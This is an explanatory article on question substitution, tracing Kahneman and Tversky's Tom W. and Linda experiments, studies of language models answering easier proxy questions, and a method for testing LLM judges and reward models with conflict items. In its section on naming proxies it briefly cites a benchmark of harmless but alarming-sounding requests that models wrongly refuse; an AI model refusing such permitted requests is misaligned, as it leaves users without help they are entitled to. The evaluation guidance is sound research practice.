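# Detecting question substitution in model judgments with paired easy and hard prompts

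## What question substitution is, and how psychologists tested for it

People who face a hard question sometimes answer an easier one instead, without noticing the swap. Suppose a friend asks what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Almost nobody knows the figure, but a person can notice how easily examples of quick breakups come to mind and turn that into a number in a second or two. The friend hears an estimate of how common such breakups are, but the number reflects how easily the speaker could think of some. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used this example in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002).

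The same substitution can easily happen in grading. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the safe dose of a drug in a confident paragraph, and a grader has to decide whether the answer is correct. The grader must look up the dose or work it out to check the answer, but can notice that it sounds confident without any effort. A grader who marks the answer correct because it sounds confident has answered the easier question and reported the result as an answer to the harder one.

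The grader in that example could be a person or a machine. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare answers. A reward model is a model trained to give a response a number, which developers use to select responses or to train another model.

The target question is the one the judge has to answer, such as "is this answer correct?" A proxy question is an easier, related question that the judge may be answering instead, such as "does this answer sound confident?" Question substitution means giving the answer to the proxy question as if it answered the target question. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, a term from Kahneman and Frederick's *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). They define it as assessing a "target attribute" of an object by substituting a related "heuristic attribute" that comes to mind more readily.

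Substitution is hard to spot in a single answer. The answer to the proxy question uses the scale that the target question calls for (a percentage, a mark, a rank), and it is often right, because confident answers are often correct and memorable events are often common. Psychologists therefore use a two-question test, which Kahneman and Frederick named the heuristic elicitation design. The experimenter asks one group of people the target question and another group the suspected proxy question about the same items, then compares the answers. Using separate groups keeps the answer to one question from influencing the answer to the other. If the two sets of answers match even where they should differ, the first group has probably been answering the proxy question.

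### Tom W.

The best-known test for question substitution was published about thirty years before the effect had a name. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) asked people about nine fields of graduate study and an imaginary student called Tom W.

One group of 69 people was told nothing about Tom and estimated the percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States enrolled in each of the nine fields. These percentages are base rates, meaning how common a category is before anything is known about the individual case.

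A second group, of 65 people, read a short personality sketch of Tom W. It described him as highly intelligent but not truly creative, fond of order and tidy systems, and with little feel for other people. It said his writing was dull and mechanical, with the occasional corny pun or flash of science fiction. This group ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each, which was the proxy question.

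The target question went to 114 psychology graduate students at three major universities. They read the same sketch and learned that a psychologist had written it during Tom's last year of high school from the results of projective tests, in which a person interprets ambiguous material such as inkblots. They ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each one now.

| Field | Estimated base rate | Mean rank for resemblance | Mean rank for likelihood |
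|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Kahneman and Tversky wrote the sketch to fit the smaller fields. Had Tom sounded like a typical humanities student, humanities would have come near the top on resemblance and near the top on likelihood too, and nobody could have told which question the third group was answering. The experiment needed what a tester of graders would call conflict items, where the right answer to the target question differs from the answer to the proxy question. In his lecture Kahneman puts the correlation between resemblance and estimated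 base rates at −.65, on a scale where −1 means that one ordering reverses the other and +1 means that they agree. (In the 1973 paper that figure belongs to judged likelihood and base rates, and the averages in the table give about −.61 for resemblance. The argument is the same with either number.)

To see what a good answer to the target question would look like, take two fields and apply Bayes' rule in its odds form:

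odds after reading the sketch = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often such a sketch would turn up among students of one field than among students of the other. Before anyone reads about Tom, the odds of humanities and education against computer science are 20 to 7, or roughly 3 to 1, so computer science is the likelier field only if sketches like his turn up about three times as often among computer science students. The ratio might be that high for an accurate and telling sketch. It should be much closer to 1 for a sketch based on dubious tests from some years earlier, and the correct ranking would then be closer to the order of the base rates. Because the fields Tom resembles more tend to have fewer students, people who answered the target question well should have produced likelihood rankings that correlated negatively with the resemblance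 rankings.

The correlation was .97, about as high as you would expect if both groups had answered the same question. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education.

The participants do not seem to have relied on the sketch because they trusted it. When Kahneman and Tversky asked them afterwards how often a prediction from projective tests would pick the right field out of the nine, their median estimate was 23%. By the first group's figures, always naming humanities and education would be right 20% of the time. Ignorance of the base rates does not explain the result either. In a follow-up study, participants ranked the fields for five students with sketches and for a student called Don, about whom they knew only that he was a first-year graduate student. Their rankings for Don correlated .74 with the base rates.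 For the other five students, the correlation between likelihood and resemblance ranged from .88 to .96, while the correlation between likelihood and base rates ranged from −.35 to .62, depending on whether the field that fitted the sketch was a large one.

*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972), an earlier report of the same research, includes a result that the journal article leaves out. After ranking the fields, the psychology students learned that Tom was in fact training to teach handicapped children, and had to explain how that squared with his personality. They could easily have said that the sketch was wrong, but only 24% mentioned the possibility. Most found something in the sketch, such as Tom's deep moral sense, that would account for the choice.

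The argument still has a gap, because people can disagree about how much weight a weak sketch deserves. A stubborn reader could hold that Tom's sketch was strong enough evidence to outweigh odds of 3 to 1. The Tom W. problem has no exact reference answer, meaning a best available correct answer for judging responses, so we know only which direction good answers should lean.

### Linda

The second experiment closes that gap because part of the right answer follows from logic. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had a degree in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Eight statements about her present life followed. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a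 bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Others included that she teaches in an elementary school and that she sells insurance.

Some respondents ranked the eight classes by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each, and others ranked them by probability. The two groups' average rankings correlated .99 according to Kahneman's lecture, or .98 according to the 1983 paper. The feminist bank teller was ranked above the bank teller by 85% of those who judged resemblance and 89% of those who judged probability.

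As a judgment of resemblance this is perfectly sensible, since Linda does sound more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. As a judgment of probability it cannot be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the chance that Linda is both can't exceed the chance that she is a bank teller:

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

Under the conjunction rule, adding a detail to a description can never make it more probable, whatever anyone believes about Linda, bank tellers or feminism. But an added detail can make the description a closer match. *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the example that a blue square is more like a blue circle than like a circle.

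The near-perfect correlation in the Linda study doesn't by itself show that people swapped the questions, because answers to two questions also correlate highly when the questions have similar right answers. In an example from Kahneman's lecture, Tversky and a colleague, Derek Koehler, had people rate the probability that the home team would win each of 20 basketball games, and later rate the relative strength of the teams. The correlation was .99, as high as Linda's, but nobody had obviously gone wrong, because relative strength is a sensible basis for guessing who will win. The logical error in the Linda study is stronger evidence of substitution, because ranking a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts can't be correct, but ranking it higher on resemblance can be. People made this error at about the rate at which the other group ranked the conjunction higher on resemblance,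 as one would expect if both groups were consulting the same impression.

Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave practising physicians short case descriptions, including one of a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked how probable various symptoms were. The list included an unlikely symptom (partial paralysis) both alone and paired with a typical one (shortness of breath). On average, the physicians ranked the pair above the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases. Across all five problems, their probability rankings correlated above .95 with a separate group of physicians' rankings of how representative each symptom was.

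### When people swap questions

Kahneman and Frederick's account gives three conditions for substitution, one of which is that the target has to be hard to assess. A friend asking for your birthday doesn't meet that condition, because you remember the answer and have no need to answer an easier question instead.

The next condition is that a related attribute comes readily to mind. Kahneman calls the ease with which a thought comes to mind its accessibility, and much of his lecture is about what raises or lowers it. People who glance at a set of lines get an impression of their average length without trying, but have to work out their total length. People also constantly form some impressions without being asked, including how similar two things are, how surprising an event is, and whether something is good or bad. These impressions are natural candidates for proxies. The attribute also has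 to be close enough to the target to pass for an answer. How much Tom resembles an engineer bears on whether he is one. His height also comes easily to mind for anyone who has met him, but nobody would give it as the probability that he is an engineer.

Finally, the person has to fail to notice the substitution on reflection. In Kahneman's account, fast, automatic thinking (System 1) proposes answers and slower, effortful thinking (System 2) is supposed to check them, but he thinks the checking is usually lax. As evidence, he cites a puzzle by Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is five cents, but the answer that springs to mind is ten cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Checking this takes only a moment, but 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of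 Michigan students gave a wrong answer.

If the last condition is right, substitution should become rarer when people know the relevant rule and something in the problem reminds them of it. The Linda studies support this, though neither knowledge nor a reminder had much effect alone. When the list included all eight statements, Stanford doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced probability courses broke the conjunction rule 85% of the time, hardly less than undergraduates with no statistics. When Tversky and Kahneman showed only the two critical statements, which makes the logical relation obvious, 82% of untrained undergraduates still rated the conjunction as more probable. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% did so on this shorter version. The rate of substitution therefore depends on the wording and layout of the problem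 as well as on what the person knows.

### Beyond probability

The definition of question substitution covers more than judgments of probability, and Kahneman also applies it to judgments of value. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) showed people headline-like statements about environmental threats, public health and other public problems, each with a one-sentence proposal for dealing with it. Different respondents answered different questions about the proposals. The study compared how 37 such causes ranked on four questions: how important the issue was, how much the respondent would donate, how strongly they supported political action, and how much moral satisfaction a contribution would bring. The rankings were all very similar. Kahneman attributes this to people having one emotional reaction to each cause and expressing it on whichever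 scale they were given.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the Linda problem. Causes that matter more may well deserve larger donations, so some agreement between the rankings is reasonable, and there is no reference answer to show how much would be too much. The agreement also doesn't show why all four target questions produced the same ordering. The idea that the ordering comes from emotion is an inference from other research on how quickly people react to things as good or bad.

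Jurors who share a feeling about a case can still disagree when they turn it into a dollar amount. In American law, punitive damages are money that a defendant pays as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, gave personal injury cases to people eligible for jury service. These people largely agreed about how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but not about how many dollars the defendant should pay. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, link this difference to the scales. Judgments were fairly uniform on a scale from 0 to 6 but erratic in dollars, which have no upper limit.

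Kahneman interprets the awards as outrage mapped onto a scale of dollars. If he is right, two jurors can feel equally outraged and still award very different sums, because they have no standard for converting outrage into dollars. A test that compared only the raw sums could then miss a substitution that both jurors had made. But the size of the firm and the degree of harm to the plaintiff also had a pronounced effect on the awards, so people weren't responding only to their outrage at the conduct.

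### The process and the answers

Kahneman describes substitution as a "silent process" in which people understand the question, immediately and confidently form an impression of something related, and don't notice that they are answering a different question. The two-question test measures only whether two sets of answers match, not any of these mental steps.

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a judgmental heuristic as a strategy that could be deliberate or not. They also allowed that some people misunderstand the task, and that others try to judge probability but are unintentionally influenced by resemblance. Any of these could produce rankings like those for Tom and Linda, so the rankings alone don't show which one occurred. By 2002 Kahneman had settled on silent substitution as the explanation, but the Tom W. evidence was still the same .97 correlation found thirty years earlier.

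Separate evidence suggests that people don't notice the substitution. For their 1981 report, Tversky and Kahneman interviewed 36 graduate students who had taken part in the experiments. More than two thirds said they had ranked the conjunction higher, gave some version of resemblance as the reason, and agreed on reflection that they had been wrong. Only one claimed to have misread the question. The interviewers acknowledged that the interview may have nudged people towards accepting the rule. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003), the journal version of the lecture, adds experiments in which people holding several digits in memory became much more likely to blurt out whatever came to mind on another task. Such findings support the idea that checking an intuitive answer takes effort and can fail.

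An experimenter can't assume that a language model or a reward model has a quick intuition and a lazy supervisor, or that what is effortless for a person is effortless for the model. Even calling a proxy question "easier" requires some separate evidence when the judge is a machine, for instance that the model answers it more accurately than the target question. Comparing answers requires none of these assumptions. An experimenter can ask a model a target question and a proxy question about the same items, include items on which the right answers differ, and count how often the answer to the target question matches the answer to the proxy question.

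## What language models did when given both questions

In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) ran the closest known equivalent of the Tom W. experiment on language models. They wrote a personality sketch of a graduate student called Adam, who is curious about plants, loves animals, enjoys solving puzzles and is good with abstract concepts. They asked five leading models of the time about three fields he might be studying: agricultural and veterinary science, business administration, and computer science.

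To get base rates, they asked what percentage of US graduate students were in each field in 2021, without mentioning Adam. For the proxy question, they showed the model the sketch and asked how similar Adam was to a typical graduate student in each field, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the target question, they showed it the same sketch and asked how probable it was that Adam was in each field.

An experimenter can't split one model into separate groups, but can start a fresh conversation for each question. Li and Rui did this, so the model kept no memory of earlier questions. They asked each question at least 150 times, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and averaged the results. These are the averages for OpenAI's GPT-4o when the prompt listed all three fields:

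| Field | Estimated base rate | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and veterinary science | 4% | .90 | .62 |
| Computer science | 13% | .58 | .24 |
| Business administration | 20% | .26 | .09 |

The probabilities follow the same order as the similarity ratings and the reverse order of the base rates. The other models (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large) behaved in much the same way. Across the five models, probability correlated with similarity at .90 to .98 and with base rate at −.88 to −.95.

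### Was Adam's sketch uninformative?

These correlations look as striking as the .97 for Tom W., but Tom W. involved nine fields and Adam only three. Li and Rui got twelve data points per model by asking about each field alone, each pair of fields, and all three together. The twelve points are therefore four estimates for each field rather than twelve independent cases, and high correlations are easy to get with so few fields.

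The sketch itself is a bigger problem because it is some evidence of the student's field. A deep love of animals is surely more common among future vets than among business students, so a good answer to the target question should favour agricultural and veterinary science to some extent. GPT-4o moved from a base rate of 4% to a probability of 62%, or from odds of 1 to 24 to about 1.6 to 1. That shift would be right if such sketches were about 39 times as common among students in that field as among other students. This seems too high for a few lines about plants and animals.

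But if the true factor were 10 and the sketch fitted all other students equally well, Bayes' rule would give probabilities of about .29 for agricultural and veterinary science, .15 for business and .10 for computer science. These probabilities would correlate .71 with GPT-4o's similarity ratings and −.76 with its base rates. Someone who answered the target question correctly could therefore produce a milder form of the same pattern.

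Li and Rui tried to rule this out by asking the models how probable the sketch would be if Adam were in a given field, and how probable it would be if he were in a different one. For agricultural and veterinary science, the ratio of the two answers was between 0.98 and 1.15 in every model. If those answers are right, the sketch is almost no evidence of whether Adam is in that field, and the models should have stayed close to the base rate.

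But these estimates contradict one another. GPT-4o put the probability of the sketch at .75 if Adam was in agricultural and veterinary science and .74 if he wasn't. One of these must be true, so the overall probability of the sketch must be about .74. For business administration, its answers were .14 and .13, which makes the overall probability of the same sketch about .13. Across the models, estimates of the sketch's probability given each field also correlated between .92 and .98 with the similarity ratings. The models may have been reporting resemblance here too, in which case their estimates can't establish that the sketch was uninformative.

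The experiment shows that the models' probabilities were inconsistent with their other answers and followed resemblance closely, but not perfectly. GPT-4o gave agricultural and veterinary science a probability of .44 when the prompt named only that field and .70 when it also listed business, although its similarity rating hardly moved (.87 and .90). Something besides resemblance must have affected the probability.

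### Changing the base rate

Li and Rui's companion experiment avoids the problem of deciding how informative a description is. It adapts a problem about engineers and lawyers from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper. In the prompt, psychologists have interviewed 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, and written a description of each. The model reads the description of a man called Jason, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and gives the probability that he is one of the computer scientists. Another version of the prompt keeps the description but swaps the numbers, so that only 25 of the professors are computer scientists.

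The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much the answer should change. Before anyone reads the description, the odds that Jason is a computer scientist are 75 to 25, or 3, in one version and 25 to 75, or 1/3, in the other. The description is the same in both, so the likelihood ratio is the same too:

odds with 75 computer scientists = 3 × likelihood ratio

odds with 25 computer scientists = 1/3 × likelihood ratio

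Dividing the first line by the second cancels the likelihood ratio and leaves 3 ÷ (1/3) = 9. People's probabilities will depend on how revealing they find the description, but everyone's odds should be 9 times as high in the version with more computer scientists.

Li and Rui wrote three descriptions. One was meant to fit both groups equally well (Jason is 30, married, able and popular with his colleagues), one fitted the stereotype of a computer scientist, and one that of a humanities professor. The table gives the ratio of the odds for the six models they tested. This ratio should be 9 in every cell.

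| Model | Uninformative description | Computer science stereotype | Humanities stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.00 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 9.00 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| Mistral Large | 3.00 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.00 | 1.52 | 1.60 |

Four of the six models used the base rate almost perfectly when the prompt gave no other information. All six largely ignored the base rate when the prompt included a stereotype. For example, when 25 of the 100 professors were computer scientists, GPT-4o gave a probability of .74 that a professor who fit the stereotype was one of them. With 75 computer scientists, the consistent answer would have been about .96, but GPT-4o gave .78.

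People seem to have given the base rate some weight whether or not the description fitted a stereotype, whereas most of the models gave it either full weight or very little. In the human studies that Li and Rui used for comparison, the split was 70 to 30, so the ratio should have been about 5.4, but it averaged about 2 in both cases.

This is much better evidence of base-rate neglect than the correlations for Adam. It is weaker evidence of question substitution, because Li and Rui didn't ask how similar Jason was to a typical professor in each field. A model that based its answer only on how strongly the description pointed to computer science, and left out the base rate, would give the same results as one that reported resemblance.

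The models could use Bayes' rule. In another of Li and Rui's problems, 15% of a city's population is at least 185 cm tall, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says an attacker was that tall. GPT-4o gave the right probability, about .41, every time. It also did far better on the Jason problem when Li and Rui changed one word of the prompt, from "indicate" the probability to "compute" it. The ratio rose from 1.25 to 9.98 for the computer science stereotype and from 1.04 to 8.51 for the humanities stereotype. They tried this wording change only on GPT-4o.

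The same approach failed with Adam, where the prompt did not supply the base rates. Li and Rui wrote four increasingly explicit instructions, the last of which told GPT-4o to estimate each quantity and then combine them using Bayes' rule. Even then, the correlation between probability and similarity was .85. GPT-4o now worked through the calculation, but it put the base rate for agricultural and veterinary science between 10% and 30%. It had said 2% to 4% when asked for that base rate separately. So a model can give a sensible base rate when asked for it directly and still fail to use it when answering the target question.

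Li and Rui suspect that reward models are partly to blame. Developers typically train a reward model on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one they rejected. Li and Rui argue that this teaches the reward model which features distinguish the two responses but not how common each kind of case is, and that the language model then picks up the same tendency from the reward model. They did not test this conjecture by comparing models before and after such training.

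### Misleading names and familiar sentences

Two years earlier, in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) looked for attribute substitution in Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. They started with simple requests that Codex always got right, such as writing a function that sums its inputs. They then asked for the function to have a name that described something else, such as "product_plus_2".

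The target question is what the function should do according to its description, and the suspected proxy is what its name suggests. Jones and Steinhardt made 90 such prompts and counted how often Codex wrote a program that did what the name suggested. They also varied where the name appeared.

| Position of the conflicting name | Correct | Followed the name | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflicting name | 100.0% | – | 0.0% |
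| Inside the description | 4.4% | 80.0% | 15.6% |
| In the code below the description | 4.4% | 70.0% | 25.6% |
| Above the description | 4.6% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

Every item here is a conflict item with an exact reference answer, unlike Tom W. and Adam, which had no such answer. Counting the programs that followed the name also separates substitution from ordinary failure. When the name came above the description, Codex was wrong about 95% of the time, but only a little over half of its programs did what the name suggested. Judged by accuracy alone, the effect of the name would have looked equally strong in all three positions.

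The experiment had no separate proxy question because the function's name made the proxy answer obvious. The odd wording of the request is a more serious weakness. A human programmer asked for a sum function called "product_plus_2" might well suspect a mistake in the description and follow the name. Jones and Steinhardt also acknowledge that code on GitHub, which made up much of Codex's training data, may match a function's name more often than its description. If so, a model that predicts what usually comes next would be expected to follow the name.

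A base model has learned to continue text plausibly but has not been trained to follow instructions. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate base models, argues that a base model's output may not be a genuine attempt at a correct answer, and that findings about base models don't necessarily carry over to models trained to follow instructions. Codex learned mainly by continuing code, so its results are weak evidence of how a present-day assistant would handle a misleading name.

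Jones and Steinhardt also tested whether Codex would simplify a harder request. They asked it for code to delete every file that imported all the software packages on a list. With one or two packages, Codex got this right on 90% of prompts. With three or more, its code wrongly deleted files at least 80% of the time, usually because it checked for any one of the packages or only the first. This fits the idea that substitution happens when the target question is hard, although a longer list also gives a model more chances to make an ordinary mistake.

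A model can sometimes base its answer on a question's grammar. In *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe reports for MIT News that an MIT-led team made training data in which each subject area had its own grammatical pattern. The team then kept the grammar of the questions but replaced the words with synonyms, opposites or random words. The models often gave the original answer even when the new question was nonsense. For example, a model that has seen many questions built like "Where is Paris located?" might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" When the team kept the meaning and changed the grammar, the models often failed to give the correct answer. The researchers found that relying on grammar in this way also lowered the performance of existing models, including GPT-4 and Llama.

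Here the model may not be answering any easier question that a person would recognise. An experimenter can ask a model how similar Adam is to a vet, but there is no natural way to ask what answer usually follows an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. The nonsense questions avoid this problem by removing the meaning, so the experimenter can check whether the model still gives the same answer.

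### Famous problems and new ones

All these results come from models that companies have since replaced, and some later studies found that models did much better. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten questions that psychologists had used to study human beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two rationally. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave mostly rational answers.

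But the Jason experiment also included these three models, and there they largely ignored the base rates whenever the description fitted a stereotype. The results may differ because Bini and colleagues used published questions, which could have been in the models' training data along with the correct answers, while Li and Rui wrote new descriptions for Jason and Adam.

The Linda problem shows how misleading a famous item can be. People still get it wrong, but a language model tested in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2024) made no conjunction errors in 100 trials, even with Linda's name changed. The human results come from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people. On a scale from 1 to 6, one group gave an average rating of 2.43 to the probability that Linda was a bank teller, and another gave 3.38 to the probability that she was a feminist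 bank teller.

The model did much worse on problems that looked less familiar. Mukherjee and Chang had a separate copy of the model invent a woman's name, an occupation and an interest, and write a short paragraph that reflected the interest. They then told the model that the woman had written the paragraph, and asked whether she was more likely to have the occupation or to have both the occupation and the interest. The model chose both 73% of the time.

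When the question was instead whether the author was more likely to be someone with the occupation or someone with both the occupation and the interest, the figure rose to 96%. The result from this wording is less convincing because the question could be read as "which kind of person would be more likely to write this?", and the more detailed description can be the right answer to that.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, October 2026) reports the same contrast in Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability without writing out any reasoning. Jev was right in all 500 responses to a well-known conjunction problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. It was wrong in all 500 responses, with an average confidence of about 95%, when given an adapted version that posed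 the same kind of choice.

To check whether the earlier result came from an unlucky wording, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of the responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine, so it was not guessing at random, even though random guessing between two options would give a similar overall rate. The order of the options also mattered, and in two scenarios reversing it raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The 15,000 responses are therefore best treated as 30 results, each measured very precisely.

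Jev's errors resemble the ones people make on the Linda problem, but Imperatrice and colleagues did not ask it the proxy question of which option better matches the description. Asking that in a separate request would show whether Jev erred mainly in scenarios where the conjunction was the better match. The effect of option order suggests that an option's resemblance to the description can't explain all of Jev's errors.

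Jev answers immediately. Reasoning models, which learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer, might do better. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on 97 well-known puzzles and on versions edited to make the answer obvious.

One of the puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Could they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and proving it takes some mathematics. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is plainly yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

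Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% of the original puzzles but only 63% of the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 fell less, from 88% to 74%, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 75% to 20%. When the models got an easy version wrong, they had often solved the famous original instead. On 22 of the 97 easy versions, OpenAI's o1 gave a wrong answer and a solution almost identical to the one for the original.

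This is a kind of question substitution, but a person would find the proxy question harder than the target. It was easier for the models, at least in the sense that they answered it correctly more often, presumably because they had seen the solution many times. Well-known questions that resemble the target are therefore worth considering as proxies for a model, as well as questions that people find simple.

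Malek and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting 64 of the easy versions with the same logic but a different setting, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans changing teams. Every model did better on these than on the easy versions that looked like the originals. Accuracy rose from 55% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 50% to 59% for o1, so familiar wording was part of the problem. But o1 still got about four in ten of the reworded puzzles wrong. o3 improved only from 75% to 80%, or about three puzzles, and companies have released much stronger reasoning models since then.

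Recent tests of base-rate neglect are less informative. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They asked for the probability that each was the doctor, before and after revealing that one of them had performed surgery. Both models gave answers close to those from Bayes' rule. But in at least 99% of trials they also said that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, the person who performed surgery would have to be the doctor whatever the base rates, so the problem gave the models little opportunity to neglect base rates.

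*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' answers to prompts with and without a possible bias trigger. Across four judgment biases, including base-rate neglect and sunk costs, the trigger shifted answers by an average of 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. This average combines all four biases, so it doesn't show how large the effect of base-rate neglect was. A warning about unreliable rules of thumb made the models slightly less accurate on these problems, so telling a model to be careful may not help the way "compute" helped GPT-4o.

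None of these studies asked a reasoning model how probable it was that a person belonged to a group and, separately, how similar the person was to the group's typical members, so Li and Rui's main result has not been tested on the kind of model most likely to produce a different one. The best evidence that reasoning models substitute one question for another comes from the altered puzzles, but the newest model tested on them was among the least affected.

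## Writing the two questions and choosing the items

Anyone who wants to run the two-question test on a grader has to do five things before collecting any answers:

1. State the target question in the exact words the judge will see.
2. List the easier questions that the judge may be answering instead.
3. Find or build a reference answer to the target question for every item.
4. Choose items, including some on which the target and proxy questions have different right answers.
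5. Give both questions the same answer format.

### Naming the proxy in advance

The target question should cover only one thing, as "Is this answer correct?" does. If the question is "Is this a good answer?", a judge that rewards a confident tone may be answering it properly, because "good" could include tone and length as well as accuracy. The table lists some common grading questions, plausible proxies for them, and example items for which the question and its proxy would have different answers.

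| Target question | Proxy question | Fails on the target, passes on the proxy | Passes on the target, fails on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | Does it sound confident? | A wrong date, stated firmly | The right date after "I think" |
| Is it relevant to the question? | Does it share many words with the question? | A reply that repeats the question's terms but answers something else | A direct answer in different words |
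| Does it treat the subject in depth? | Is it long? | Five paragraphs that make one point | A short paragraph that explains the cause and the exceptions |
| Is it safe? | Is it polite? | Courteous instructions for making a poison | A curt but harmless reply |
| Is the reasoning sound? | Is the layout tidy? | Numbered steps, one of which doesn't follow | A valid proof in one messy paragraph |

Most targets have more than one possible proxy. A judge of safety might respond to politeness or to alarming words in the request. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a set of test items for reward models, includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A refusal is the wrong response to these. Proxies also tend to occur together. Long answers often have headings and bullet points, for example, so a tester who measures only length may attribute an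 effect of formatting to length.

The tester should write down the list before seeing any verdicts. An answer has dozens of measurable features, and one of them will probably match the verdicts by luck. If 20 independent features have no real connection with the verdicts, and each has a 5% chance of passing a significance test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, a study of how language models word their mistakes, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) publicly registered their hypotheses before scoring 5,620 responses from five models. One hypothesis was that models still sound sure of themselves when they are wrong. The researchers also listed every later departure from their plan, so readers can decide which ones matter.

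A proxy named in advance can also be wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes judges that graded students' maths solutions badly, perhaps because real students write less tidily than language models. To test this, the researchers took 72 solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the logic. The judge still made a large error on 88.9% of them. Because these solutions were chosen for their bad grades, some improvement was likely by chance alone, so untidiness seems to explain very few of the errors.

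### Getting the right answers right

Reference answers are easiest to get for code and mathematics, because a tester can run the code or look up the solution. *JudgeBench* (2024) has ready-made pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. On most other subjects people have to check the answers, and they can agree with each other and still be wrong. Sadi and colleagues' two raters agreed on correctness for 92.5% of the answers they both scored. But both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, against their own rubric, and the team had to relabel 247 replies. Fourteen of the 142 questions also referred to answer options that the prompt didn't show.

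Although there is no answer key for depth, a tester can know which of two responses is deeper by making the shallower one from a good response, removing an important qualification and padding the rest. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built items in roughly this way in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They had GPT-4o write a sound answer and a flawed one, with omission as one of four kinds of flaw, and then made a version in which the flawed answer was about twice as long.

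### Why conflict items carry the test

Suppose a tester collects 50 correct answers that all sound confident and 50 wrong answers that all sound hesitant. A judge that accurately assesses correctness and a judge that approves whatever sounds confident will both approve the 50 correct answers and reject the rest. Both score 100%, so the tester can't tell them apart by their verdicts, and adding more items of this kind won't help.

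The two judges disagree only on conflict items. The table shows this for four answers to the question "What is the smallest prime number greater than 50?" The right answer is 53, since 51 is 3 × 17.

| | Sounds confident | Sounds hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "It is definitely 53." Both judges approve. | "I'm not sure, but I think it's 53." Only the honest judge approves. |
| **Wrong** | "It is definitely 51." Only the substituting judge approves. | "I'm not sure, but I think it's 51." Both judges reject. |

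A test needs both conflict cells, the confident wrong answer and the hesitant correct one, because a judge could fail the first by approving everything or the second by rejecting everything. Only a judge that fails both, and gets the other two cells right, is behaving as if it had answered the question about tone.

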